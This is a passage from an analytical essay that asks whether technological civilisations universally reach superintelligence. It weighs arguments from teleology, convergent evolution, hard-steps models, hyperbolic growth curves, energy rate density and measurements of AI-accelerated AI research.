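Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, argue that writers on AI have often filled this gap with teleology, the idea that history moves towards a goal. Their earliest example is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated the growth of coal extraction into a law of acceleration, extended the law to thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil traced accelerating returns back to the Big Bang and called the singularity humanity's destiny.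 Other writers have dropped the talk of destiny but describe technology as a force with its own momentum, which Fisher and Severini regard as the same assumption in another form.

They distinguish strong transformationalists, who treat a radical transformation by AI as certain, from weak ones, who treat it as probable. Justifying the strong position would require certainty that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They conclude that such certainty is closer to faith than to science, but they do not rule out a defence of the weak position.

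The criticism fits Smart closely, since he describes the future of civilisations as the development of an organism with a fixed destination. It fits Dick in part. He gives cultural evolution a direction and calls the process goal-oriented, but he also offers a mechanism, which is that intelligence gives an advantage over rivals. A defender of universality can fairly reply that the origin of a belief does not show that it is false, and that a mechanism needs no goal. But the defender then has to show that the mechanism operates in every civilisation, since they can no longer rely on a goal built into the universe to guarantee it.

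Fisher and Severini add that believing superintelligence is inevitable can help bring it about, because competitors who expect someone to build it try to build it first. If humanity reaches superintelligence partly for this reason, its example will be weaker evidence about other species, which may never have held the belief.

*On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) argues that "inevitable" covers the whole of the future, and over a long enough time almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Borretti compares going from "this will happen eventually" to "we might as well do it now" with a mortal deciding to die today. He therefore suggests saying "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, and denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. He counts only two companies at the frontier of AI, both in the same city, and says they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance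 it slightly. The people capable of the work are a small group who move between the same few employers. He doubts that something so centralised could be inevitable, and argues that societies have given up valuable technologies before, such as nuclear power.

He says the trends that supposedly lead to superintelligence can also be extended to other futures, such as a world of uploaded human minds. This objection is stronger against the idea of historical destiny than against the universality claim, because uploaded minds would be emulations, which Chalmers regards as a possible first step to AI+. A civilisation that chose them might therefore reach superintelligence by another route.

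Proponents also have a good reply on centralisation. An industry can be concentrated because its product is new and expensive, and if costs fall, more people will be able to make it. Superintelligence could therefore be far from inevitable within 10 years but close to inevitable within 10,000. Borretti allows that humans may well not be the dominant intelligence a million years from now. He is concerned with what people should do today, and the distant future is a poor excuse for getting that wrong. The universality claim covers a species' whole history, so it can survive his argument as long as it isn't used to predict a civilisation's next decade.

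The strong claim that every technological species reaches superintelligence fails, because nothing in the theory rules out a species meeting a permanent defeater (an obstacle that prevents it from getting there). A weaker claim about how many species reach it depends on how common defeaters are, and no argument from the nature of intelligence can establish that.

The conditional claim is much easier to defend. Chalmers's premises give good reason to expect that a species will eventually reach superintelligence if it survives, keeps improving its science and computers, and nobody stops the work on greater minds. This assumes that intelligence has no low ceiling and that the returns on further work do not collapse. Walsh and Thorstad make it doubtful that this would happen quickly, but the claim does not depend on speed.

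Put that way, however, the claim excludes civilisations that hold back as well as those that meet disaster. To cover civilisations that ban greater minds but advance in other fields, it needs the further premise that no such ban lasts. Dick's principle and Bostrom's conjecture both assume this. The best theoretical reason to believe it is that progress in neighbouring fields keeps making the ban easier to break. A theory of intelligence cannot establish whether a civilisation can strengthen its enforcement fast enough to keep up.

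## Evidence from repeated evolution and repeated invention

Theory gives little idea of how many intelligent species would follow the human route to computers, though it can describe what they could build. Nobody can rerun Earth's history to find out, but some parts of it happened more than once. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times in separate lineages, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded from this that evolving an eye is not at all improbable. A trait that arose only once may have depended on luck. We can therefore count how often each step that led to computers happened independently.

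No species is known to have gone from computers to superintelligence, so repeated evolution and invention are only indirect evidence on whether a singularity is universal. They show how far separate lineages and societies converge before that point.

### The bias in our own case

Shulman and Bostrom's objection to Chalmers applies here too, since any intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anybody to observe them. We could not exist unless life, complex cells and language had appeared on Earth, so their appearance is weak evidence that they were easy to evolve. A second, separate origin is much better evidence, because we would exist without it.

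Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, modelled this statistically, treating each step as a random event with a constant chance per unit of time. They then asked which average waiting times fit the fossil record. For steps that happened once and that observers depend on, arbitrarily long average waits remain possible, even a million billion years. One independent repeat is enough to rule out such extremes. Multicellular life arose more than 40 times, so it cannot be astronomically rare where simpler cells exist.

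Some philosophers think we can infer more than this from our existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour possible universes in proportion to how many observers they contain, so a universe with 10 billion civilisations would start out a billion times more likely than one with 10. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this assumption would overturn their conclusion that intelligent life is rare. They did not adopt it, because the same reasoning would make an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before any astronomical observations.

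### Clever animals, and one that builds

There is fairly good evidence that complex cognition evolved more than once. The lineages leading to crows and mammals split about 320 million years ago, yet the review *Time in mind* (2026) reports that corvids, the crow family, resemble great apes in their memory for particular events, flexible planning and social understanding. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) gives brain weights of only 1 to 25 grams for corvids and parrots, compared with about 400 grams for chimpanzees. Bird brains also lack the layered cortex that many neuroscientists consider critical for complex thought.

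Whales and dolphins reached a similar level of intelligence, though their cortex evolved very differently from that of primates. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (2007) attributes the resemblance largely to similar social demands. Social life cannot be the whole explanation, because octopuses and their relatives also learn and remember well, and *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (2018) describes them as relatively non-social. Their lineage split from that of vertebrates more than 550 million years ago. Intelligence therefore arose separately at least four times, in apes, corvids, cetaceans and cephalopods, and *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021) adds elephants.

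How many times intelligence has evolved depends on how it is defined. Bains and Schulze-Makuch, in *The Cosmic Zoo* (2016), define it as combining experience to anticipate the future, which many animals can do. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) criticises the common view that intelligence is a single general ability that varies by degree and evolved repeatedly, as wings did. If this criticism is right, a crow's memory for hidden food and an ape's skill with tools may be separate adaptations, and counting them together would overstate how often anything like human intelligence began to evolve.

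Intelligence also doesn't seem necessary for a lineage to last. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that horseshoe crabs, which have nothing close to general intelligence, have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. This counts against the idea that evolution favours intelligence everywhere, though it doesn't show that intelligence is harmful.

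Cumulative technology has taken off in only one lineage. Mayr thought human-like intelligence was very unlikely to evolve, since only one of about 50 billion species had evolved it. Carl Sagan replied that it could still be likely overall if many routes led to it, even if each route was unlikely. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether humans are unique. Other animals also use tools, solve problems and learn across generations, so humans may differ only in degree. Several human-like species, including Neanderthals, may have been on the same path until modern humans took over the niche. Mills and colleagues also note that an industrial species tens or hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no trace that geologists could recognise. This possibility makes the count uncertain, but it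 isn't evidence of a second case.

Language may be what sets humans apart. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that only two steps on the way to technology were fundamentally hard, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each needs a code and an interpreter at the same time. A word is useless to the first speaker if no listener understands it, and listeners have no reason to evolve an ability to interpret words that nobody uses. A population can come close to having both and still slip back because of small errors or cheating. Once a species has language, it can store symbols outside the brain and combine them without limit, so knowledge accumulates. Prokopenko and colleagues expect this to hold for dolphins or extraterrestrials too.

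They present this as a conjecture, and linguists disagree about the facts it depends on. If language emerged gradually, with every small improvement helping its speakers, it could be about as likely to evolve as an eye. If it needed 20 separate genetic changes that were useless until all were present, and each had an even chance of occurring, the chance of getting all 20 would be about one in a million.

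### Farming, cities and writing

Later steps happened repeatedly, though only within our own species. People had been living in the Americas for several thousand years before anyone farmed, so American farmers did not learn from Eurasian ones. The approximate dates of the best-known independent beginnings, in years before the present, are:

| Region | Farming | Cities | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
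| Mesopotamia and nearby lands | 11,000 | 5,500 | 5,200 |
| China | 9,000 | 4,500 | 3,200 |
| Mesoamerica | 9,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Andes and coastal Peru | 8,000 | 4,600 | None; officials kept records on knotted cords |
| New Guinea highlands | 7,000 | None | None |

Archaeologists also count eastern North America and several other places as independent centres of farming. Egyptian writing is nearly as old as Mesopotamian writing, and scholars disagree about whether the Egyptians borrowed the idea. A cautious count therefore includes at least six origins for farming, four for cities and three for writing. In the three regions that certainly invented writing, it came roughly 6,000 years after farming, which looks like a common path. But New Guinea's highlanders farmed for 7,000 years without building cities.

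These repeats are less independent than they look. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, yet people on unconnected continents all took up farming in the last 4 per cent of that time, after the last ice age. A warmer and steadier climate is the obvious candidate for a common cause. These farmers also shared language and the same kind of brain and hands. The six origins of farming are therefore good evidence of what humans do in a mild climate, but they are closer to one case than to six as evidence of what other species would do. Some ants have farmed fungus for tens of millions of years without developing anything like writing.

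### Industry and computers

Industrialisation began once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and computing began once, in the connected scientific world of the 1940s. These single origins do not show that every other society failed to take the same steps, because an invention that spreads quickly leaves others little time to make it independently. Mesoamericans invented writing more than 2,000 years after Mesopotamians, and had that long because no one brought it to them. Industry spread far faster. Japan opened its first railway in 1872, only 47 years after the first public steam railway opened in England.

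Suppose five other regions would each have industrialised independently after an average of 5,000 more years, and that British industry took 150 years to reach them all. The chance that none would industrialise independently in those 150 years is about 86 per cent. If the average wait had been five million years, the chance would be over 99.9 per cent. A single origin is likely in both cases, so seeing one hardly helps us choose between them.

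By 1750, several regions had had cities, writing and iron for about 2,000 years without industrialising, so the step to industry was slow even for well-equipped societies. By contrast, the last step to computers was quick once the groundwork existed. Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer running in Berlin by 1941, British codebreakers had an electronic one by 1944, and an American team had one by the end of 1945. Wartime secrecy kept these groups largely apart, but they shared the same mathematics and electrical engineering, so they are not equivalent to three civilisations inventing the computer independently.

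Repeated invention gives some support to Vinge's argument that a ban only lets someone else develop the technology first. If Mesopotamian rulers had banned writing, people in China and Mesoamerica would presumably have invented it anyway. Banning the first computer in one country would have delayed computers by only a few years.

### How hard were the earlier steps?

The timing of evolution offers another way to judge steps that happened once. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) updated an argument Carter first made in 1983. Humans appeared when Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should probably have appeared earlier. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be an odd coincidence, because biology and the physics of stars have no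 obvious reason to run on similar timescales. Carter preferred a third possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets run out of time and observers appear only on the few where it evolved unusually fast.

In this model a hard step is one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws of a die, but hard in a dozen. When a hard step does happen in time, it is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. If n such steps must happen in order, they therefore divide the window into n + 1 parts of equal average length, and step number r has an expected date of

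t(r) = T × r/(n + 1)

where T is the length of the window. With T at 10 billion years and the last step at 5 billion, n is 1. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth uninhabitable in about 1 billion years, which cuts T to 6 billion and raises n to 5. Given the scatter, Carter considered anything from four to eight plausible. His list of six consists of the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells, sex, large animals and civilisation. The gaps between the later steps range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, reasonably close to the even spacing that the model predicts.

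The formula contains no average waiting times, so we cannot tell how hard the steps were from their even spacing. If each of six steps took 60 billion years on average, about one planet in 800 million would complete them all in 6 billion years. If the steps took longer, fewer planets would complete them in that time, but those that did would show the same spacing.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the odds for four steps (life, complex cells, sex and intelligence). They assigned about 99 per cent or more of the probability to average waiting times so long that Earth had less than a 1 per cent chance of completing the steps in time. Much of this result came from their starting assumptions, which allowed average waits of up to 10 billion billion years and put 82 per cent of the probability in that range before they used any fossil dates. Fossil dates cannot be used to tell a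 very long average wait from a far longer one.

Mills and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* in 2025 that humans evolved late in Earth's history because the conditions they need developed late. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and open fires need about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its modern level only about 400 million years ago, so neither humans nor industry based on fire could have existed during the first 91 per cent of Earth's history.

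Schulze-Makuch and Bains offer other explanations for steps that seem to have happened once. The first lineage to succeed may have taken the niche and shut out later ones, as early photosynthesising bacteria may have done. A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions in which it arose, which they call "pulling up the ladder". Or the step may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. For example, a second group of single-celled organisms acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists know of only three living species in that group, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants descended from the first. If a similarly small group had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had existed.

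Carter answered the oxygen argument by pointing out that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may itself have been a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues reply that oxygen was bound to rise once photosynthesis had evolved, and that the first great rise may have taken as little as 100,000 years. But their reply works only if photosynthesis itself was likely to evolve. They offer an explanation for why it originated only once, but have no second example of it. They present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted that model.

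I find their case strongest for the timing of humans. If the window opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, we arrived less than a third of the way through it. Carter's formula puts a single hard step at the halfway point, so our date fits one hard step or none after the rise in oxygen, but not five. Language could still be that one step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise found that allowing for oxygen made faster evolution more plausible but did not rule out extreme rarity.

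Hard steps before technology affect how many technological species exist, and may help to explain the Fermi paradox, but they do not affect what those species do next. Even if only one species in a galaxy ever builds computers, it could still be true that every species that builds them reaches a singularity.

### Whether intelligence leads to technology

Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, questions whether advanced minds need technology. In his view, civilisation compensates for human limits. Writing supports a poor memory, instruments extend weak senses, and computers make up for slow reasoning. A being with unlimited memory, senses and reasoning would need none of these aids. Vinn suggests that technological civilisations eventually produce beings close to this ideal and then abandon their technology, much as in Smart's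 hypothesis. Such beings might also evolve without a technological stage.

The animal evidence supports part of this. Dolphins and crows have long had complex minds without civilisation, so intelligence does not have to lead to technology. But they also have many limits, which have not led them to build anything like a library, so a need for technology is evidently not enough to produce it. The direct route has no known example either, since every mind that has evolved on Earth has a finite memory and narrow senses. Vinn's other route favours the universality claim, because he presumes that all successful technological civilisations create minds greater than their own. He disputes only that they would remain technological afterwards.

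Döbler (2020) argues in *The concept of developmental relativity*, as summarised by Wright (2021) in *SETI in 2020*, that conventional radio searches wrongly assume that many species develop technology along a common path. Human history gives this argument some support, since technology has varied even within our own species. The Incas ran a large empire without writing, and Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but used no carts. Another species could differ much more. For example, one that lived under water could not light a fire and would need another way to work metal, if one exists.

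The case for convergence is that different starting points often lead to similar solutions, as with eyes, planning and cities. This case is strong for abilities that help an animal or a society immediately, but weak for long sequences in which each invention depends on the last. Döbler's doubt is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that most intelligent species build radios than to the claim that species with computers go on to superintelligence, since a technological species, as defined here, already has computers. Its other sciences may still have developed in a different order from ours. If it understood heredity and brains long before it had good computers, it might improve its own minds first and reach superintelligence without building a thinking machine.

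## Evidence from long-run growth curves

Repeated inventions show which steps separate societies took, but some researchers have studied how quickly the steps followed one another. They found that population and technology on Earth grew along curves that reach infinity in the first half of the twenty-first century, and a few inferred that other planets with intelligent life go through the same acceleration. The point where such a curve reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity, and the year it falls in is the curve's singular date. The curves include no measurements of machine intelligence, so a singular date is not direct evidence about superintelligence.

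### The population curve

The best-known example concerns the number of people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, took 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years and fitted them with the equation

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero, and N becomes infinite, on Friday 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's 115th birthday. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles every time the remaining time halves. This is very nearly the case e = 1 of the general growth equation. The three researchers reasoned that fruit flies in a jar compete until their numbers level off, whereas people cooperate and invent, so a larger population finds it easier to grow.

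| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula gives a world population of 179 billion a year before the singular date. The actual population was about 8.3 billion as the date arrived, according to *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, an article on the Slovene news site 24ur.

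Sources disagree about when actual population growth departed from the curve. The social scientist Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, puts it in the early 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, puts it around 1993. Both dates can be right, because the percentage growth rate peaked in the early 1960s and the shape of the actual curve changed soon afterwards, but the population was then slightly above the formula's figure and did not fall below it until the 1990s.

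The formula also gives too low a population for the year 1, at 95 million compared with modern estimates of about 170 to 300 million. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports that the demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press agency the model fits very well from about 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century. It also reports a criticism by the economist Javier Birchenall, who thinks the mistake was to turn a passing demographic pattern into a timeless law.

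Von Foerster wanted governments to keep the population at a chosen level with a "peoplo-stat", for instance by heavily taxing families with more than two children. No world authority ever set one up. Growth slowed mostly because people in one country after another had fewer children, until the global fertility rate was less than half its 1960 level. In the earlier feedback loop, more people had produced more inventions, which improved food and health, which led to more people. The loop weakened when becoming richer and healthier no longer led families to have more children. So runaway growth can slow without any deliberate restraint.

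### Curves through the milestones of history

Reliable population figures go back only a few thousand years. To look further back, Theodore Modis in Geneva and the physicist Alexander Panov in Moscow independently compiled lists of turning points in the history of life and technology.

Modis's list has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He took his dates from popular science books, an encyclopaedia, a museum timeline and correspondence with a biochemist. Many entries combine several events under one date. One, for example, covers the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. The list is usually known as Kurzweil's series because Ray Kurzweil reprinted it as "canonical milestones" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

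Panov's list has 19 entries, from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. He looked for crises of the biosphere, and later of human society, that ended in a new kind of order. He shared no sources with Modis, and most of his were by Russian scientists.

Korotayev analysed both lists in the same way. He measured the gap between each milestone and the next, and divided 1 by the gap to get a rate in milestones per year. He then tried different singular dates, fitted a power law to the rate and the time left before each date, and kept the date with the smallest squared errors. For Kurzweil's series the best fit was

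rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999 (R² is 1 when every point lies exactly on the curve). On this formula, milestones came about once a century around 1829 and about once a millennium around the year 29. For Panov's series the best fit was 1.886/(2027 − t), with almost the same R². Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential, but an exponential curve has no singular date and fits his own data much worse.

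Korotayev had many complaints about how both men chose, described and dated their milestones. He began to take the lists seriously only when two independent lists gave nearly the same formula, with the same exponent as von Foerster's and almost the same date.

Even so, Korotayev does not expect progress to become thousands of times faster around 2029. World population growth began to slow decades before its singular date, and he thinks technology and the economy have slowed too. He therefore reads the date as a sign of an inflexion point, after which development gradually slows. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, claims that independent calculations agree on a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev disputes this, pointing out that Kurzweil never fitted a curve to find a singular date, and that Panov did but got 2004.

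### How much of the curve comes from the list

The pattern of gaps between milestones depends heavily on which events are counted. Modis and Panov found gaps that shrink over time. Carter's list of hard steps covers much of the same history and draws on the same fossil record, but its gaps are roughly even, as his model predicts.

Modis and Panov also chose their milestones in hindsight. Every entry on Modis's list from the last 30 million years concerns apes or humans, including the first orangutan. Someone compiling a history of birds or flowering plants would have few entries for that period, so their curve would flatten where his steepens.

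A second bias comes from remembering recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the rate is 2 divided by the age. This is a hyperbola whose singular date is the moment of writing, and its constant of 2 is close to the 2.054 in Korotayev's formula. A historian with the same habit in 1200 would have found a singular date around 1200. The agreement between two independent lists is therefore weaker evidence than Korotayev thinks, because the people who compiled them lived at the same time and may have shared the same habit.

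The R² of 0.999 overstates how well the formula fits. If the formula were exact, every gap would be 49 per cent of the time left before 2029. In Modis's list, the gap from the first mammals to the first flowering plants is 34 per cent, and the gap from the first stone tools to *Homo sapiens* is 75 per cent. These differences hardly lower R² because the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion years. The old milestones also don't help to fix the singular date, since moving it by 30 years changes the time left after the first stone tools by about 0.001 per cent. The date therefore depends on a handful of recent entries, such as the transistor and the internet.

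These biases cast doubt on the exact formula and the date calculated from it, but not on the fact that technology has sped up. Stone tools changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years, while a person born in 1900 could have seen both the first aeroplane and the Moon landing.

### Singular dates that move

The physicists Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) refitted the curves and tried to explain them in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. They got a singularity date of 2058, give or take 18 years, for Kurzweil's series, and 2016, give or take 3 years, for Panov's. For population, with data up to 2020, they got 2084.

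Part of the change in the date from Kurzweil's series comes from an error. Modis counted back from the year 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted the same ages back from 2020, which puts the invention of the transistor in 1970. Correcting this would bring their date back to about 2038, close to Korotayev's 2029 given the margin of error. The other changes are harder to dismiss. Panov's list has produced the dates 2004, 2016 and 2027, depending on the method, and the date estimated from population data moved by 57 years as newer data came in.

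Bellina and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from the 1960 paper. They write that Charlemagne, with data up to the year 800, would have put the singular date 300 years ahead, and Napoleon only 30 years ahead. These figures can't be right as distances into the future. On a simple hyperbola, the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate, so a date 30 years ahead requires growth of more than 3 per cent a year, but world population in Napoleon's time was growing by about half a per cent. The figures make more sense as errors, with Charlemagne missing 2026 by up to 300 years and Napoleon by up to 30. In that case, the estimates were improving until growth itself changed.

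In the early 2020s the world gained about 75 million people a year on a base of roughly 8 billion. By the same rule, this puts the singular date more than a century ahead. The date has moved later, as we would expect when population growth is slowing.

Bellina and colleagues also argue that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. Births and inventions happen one at a time, and a model that moves forward in fixed steps, such as years, gives a finite number at every step. This is correct, but the growth is still extremely fast. In the yearly version of the population equation, once the population doubles within a year, it grows more than three-million-fold in five years. Something else would have to slow the growth long before that, whether or not the equation contains an infinity.

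Their own forecast of milestones also leads to an infinity. They predict the next milestone for about 2045 and another for about 2065, after their singular date of 2058, and conclude that the concept of a singularity does not apply to the discrete model. But in their model each step lasts until the next milestone, and each gap is about two-thirds as long as the one before. If the calculation continues in the same way, infinitely many milestones would occur before about 2103.

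### Energy and many ordinary singularities

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson avoids lists of milestones by measuring a physical quantity. Energy rate density, as Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, defines it, is the amount of energy that passes through a system per second for each unit of its mass. He uses it as a measure of complexity. In watts per kilogram, his approximate values are:

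| System | Energy rate density (W/kg) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Animals | 0.3 to 10 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 4 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| World society today | 50 |
| People in rich countries | 200 |
| Jet aircraft | 3,000 |

The values for human societies are all the energy people use, including fuel, divided by their body mass. They rise faster and faster, but Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, finds no sign in them of an event of unique importance. He uses "singularity" to mean a major evolutionary milestone and counts many of them, including the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and the birth of language. Machines more complex than people would be another. He considers new forms of complexity inevitable and thinks some may eventually surpass humanity and its tools, but he also thinks people and machines could coexist, as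 plants and animals do.

Chaisson himself warns that energy rate density does not necessarily measure intelligence. An old-fashioned 60-watt light bulb weighs about 30 grams, so its energy rate density is about 2,000 watts per kilogram, more than 100 times that of a human brain. The measure therefore can't show that superintelligence is coming, or that its arrival would be an ordinary event.

His work on energy does supply a limit that applies beyond Earth, because all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. If humanity's use of non-renewable energy keeps growing by 2 per cent a year, he calculates, the waste heat alone will warm the planet by about 3 °C in roughly 280 years, even without greenhouse gases. A civilisation on any similar planet would have to switch to sunlight that already reaches the surface, move industry into space or stop the growth. This limits how long such growth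 can continue, but 280 years may be plenty of time to build superintelligence.

### From Earth's curve to other worlds

Panov, in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, extends the argument from Earth to all civilisations. He starts from his own version of the curve, in which each phase of evolution is about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. He estimates that the length of the phases approaches zero at 2004, give or take 15 years. Since every phase ends in a crisis, crises cluster near that date in what he calls "a crisis of crises". Real events can't come infinitely fast, so the old pattern has to give way to a new one. He expects the change to last roughly the first half of this century.

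He then supposes, without separate evidence, that the same pattern holds on every planet where life can produce an intelligent civilisation. If so, civilisations have radio for only a few decades before their crisis, and astronomers are very unlikely to detect one during that time. Any civilisation they do find will almost certainly have survived its crisis.

Panov argues that survivors must share four traits:

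- They have effective ways to deter aggression, because otherwise their weapons would destroy them.
- They limit material consumption and use resources efficiently.
- They have overcome the self-interest of states and companies enough to act as a planet.
- Their concern for the environment has become almost a social instinct.

Panov calls these restrictions on destructive technology "humanization", although they may include laws and punishments as well as ethics. The restrictions would extend to other worlds, so surviving civilisations would be reluctant to reshape their planetary systems. They would have little energy to spare and would send messages in narrow beams, which few others would receive. Panov offers this as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox.

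Nazaretyan proposes a mechanism in which a society stays stable only if its cultural restraints keep up with the power of its technology. In his account, societies whose weapons or farming methods outgrew their restraints collapsed, and better-regulated ones survived. As evidence he cites estimates that the share of people who die by violence has fallen over the millennia, even though weapons have become far deadlier. He applies the same condition to any planetary civilisation.

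This selection worked on Earth because there were many societies. When one ruined its fields, others carried on elsewhere. A global crisis would leave no others to take over, so the survival of better-regulated societies in the past doesn't mean that a planetary civilisation will survive such a crisis. Panov accepts that humanity may fail, and claims only that any survivors have these traits.

That conditional claim also needs support. A species that was never aggressive might not need strong deterrence, and one with few members might never strain its resources. Panov derived the four traits from the dangers facing humans, so they may be what humans would need to survive rather than traits that all surviving species share.

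The crisis Panov describes is also a different event from the arrival of superintelligence. A civilisation could pass through it without building a superintelligence, and the survivors he describes, who limit their technology and consumption, seem more likely than most to practise restraint. Even if Panov is right that every civilisation faces such a crisis, it doesn't follow that every civilisation develops superintelligence.

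The mechanism that Bellina and colleagues propose is a better reason to expect similar curves elsewhere. New things arise by combining existing ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things. Ten elements allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. If enough of them work, invention accelerates, and this reasoning is not specific to humans. But when the theory is applied to milestones, the elements are the milestones themselves, such as the first orangutan and the wheel, and Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism in that case. United States patents suit the theory better, since each patent combines several technology codes. The number of patents has grown only exponentially since about 1900, so the trend does not point to a date when it would become infinite. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention,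 but they are the most direct one among the datasets studied.

Even if the gaps shrank by the same ratio on every planet, not every planet would reach the same point. With Panov's ratio, the whole sequence lasts 1.6 times as long as its first phase. On Earth the first phase took about 2.5 billion years, which gives the observed total of 4 billion. If it took 5 billion years on another planet, the whole sequence would take 8 billion, longer than the 6 billion years that Carter's later estimate allows for Earth.

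For a species that already has radio and computers, only the last part of the curve matters, and that part has the least evidence. Panov's list has one entry, the information revolution of 1950, between 1900 and his singular date. He added the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 to measure the interval after 1950. Two events on one planet can't show how often technological species speed up or slow down after inventing computers.

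## Measurements of AI that speeds up AI research

Growth curves provide little evidence about what happens after a species invents computers. Humans are now in that period, with a few AI companies using AI to develop better AI, and researchers can measure how much this speeds up the work.

All the measurements come from one species, but some could apply to others. If the feedback loop between AI and AI research closes because of how computation and learning work, it should close for any species that builds computers, since an algorithm that halves the calculation needed for a task does so on every planet. But it may never close for a species without investors or rival companies if it depends on continued investment and competition between companies.

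### The condition for runaway growth

Software efficiency is how much a system can do with a given amount of computing. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large. The time per doubling therefore changes each round by the ratio

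2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the ratio is below 1 and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In terms of the earlier growth equation, e = 1 − 1/r. If the first doubling takes a year, the first three rounds look like this:

| Doubling | Work needed (r = 1.2) | Months (r = 1.2) | Work needed (r = 0.7) | Months (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
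| Second | 1.8 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 16.2 |
| Third | 3.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 21.7 |

With r = 1.2, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take a little over six years, and infinitely many would take about nine. With r = 0.7, ten doublings take more than 50 years, which is not an explosion but is still within a human lifetime. A low r, like Thorstad's diminishing returns, therefore affects how fast the process goes more than where it ends.

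Economists can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assumed that both triple every year, which gives r = 1, exactly on the dividing line. The estimates of software progress they collected vary widely. For the first stage of training alone, one study found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest. For the whole process, others found 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. If research effort tripled every year, these figures would put r at about 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. If effort only doubled, the low end of estimates for growth in laboratory staff, each value of r would be more than 50% higher.

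So nobody knows whether the true value of r is above or below 1, and it may differ between species. The difficulty of finding a better learning algorithm depends partly on mathematics, which is the same for every species, but people measured r while human researchers did most of the work and the supply of chips was growing fast. With r so close to 1, a modest difference in how another species does research could decide whether its growth speeds up or slows down.

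### What the laboratories report about themselves

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that the share of its own AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks on Anthropic's chart but completed none autonomously.

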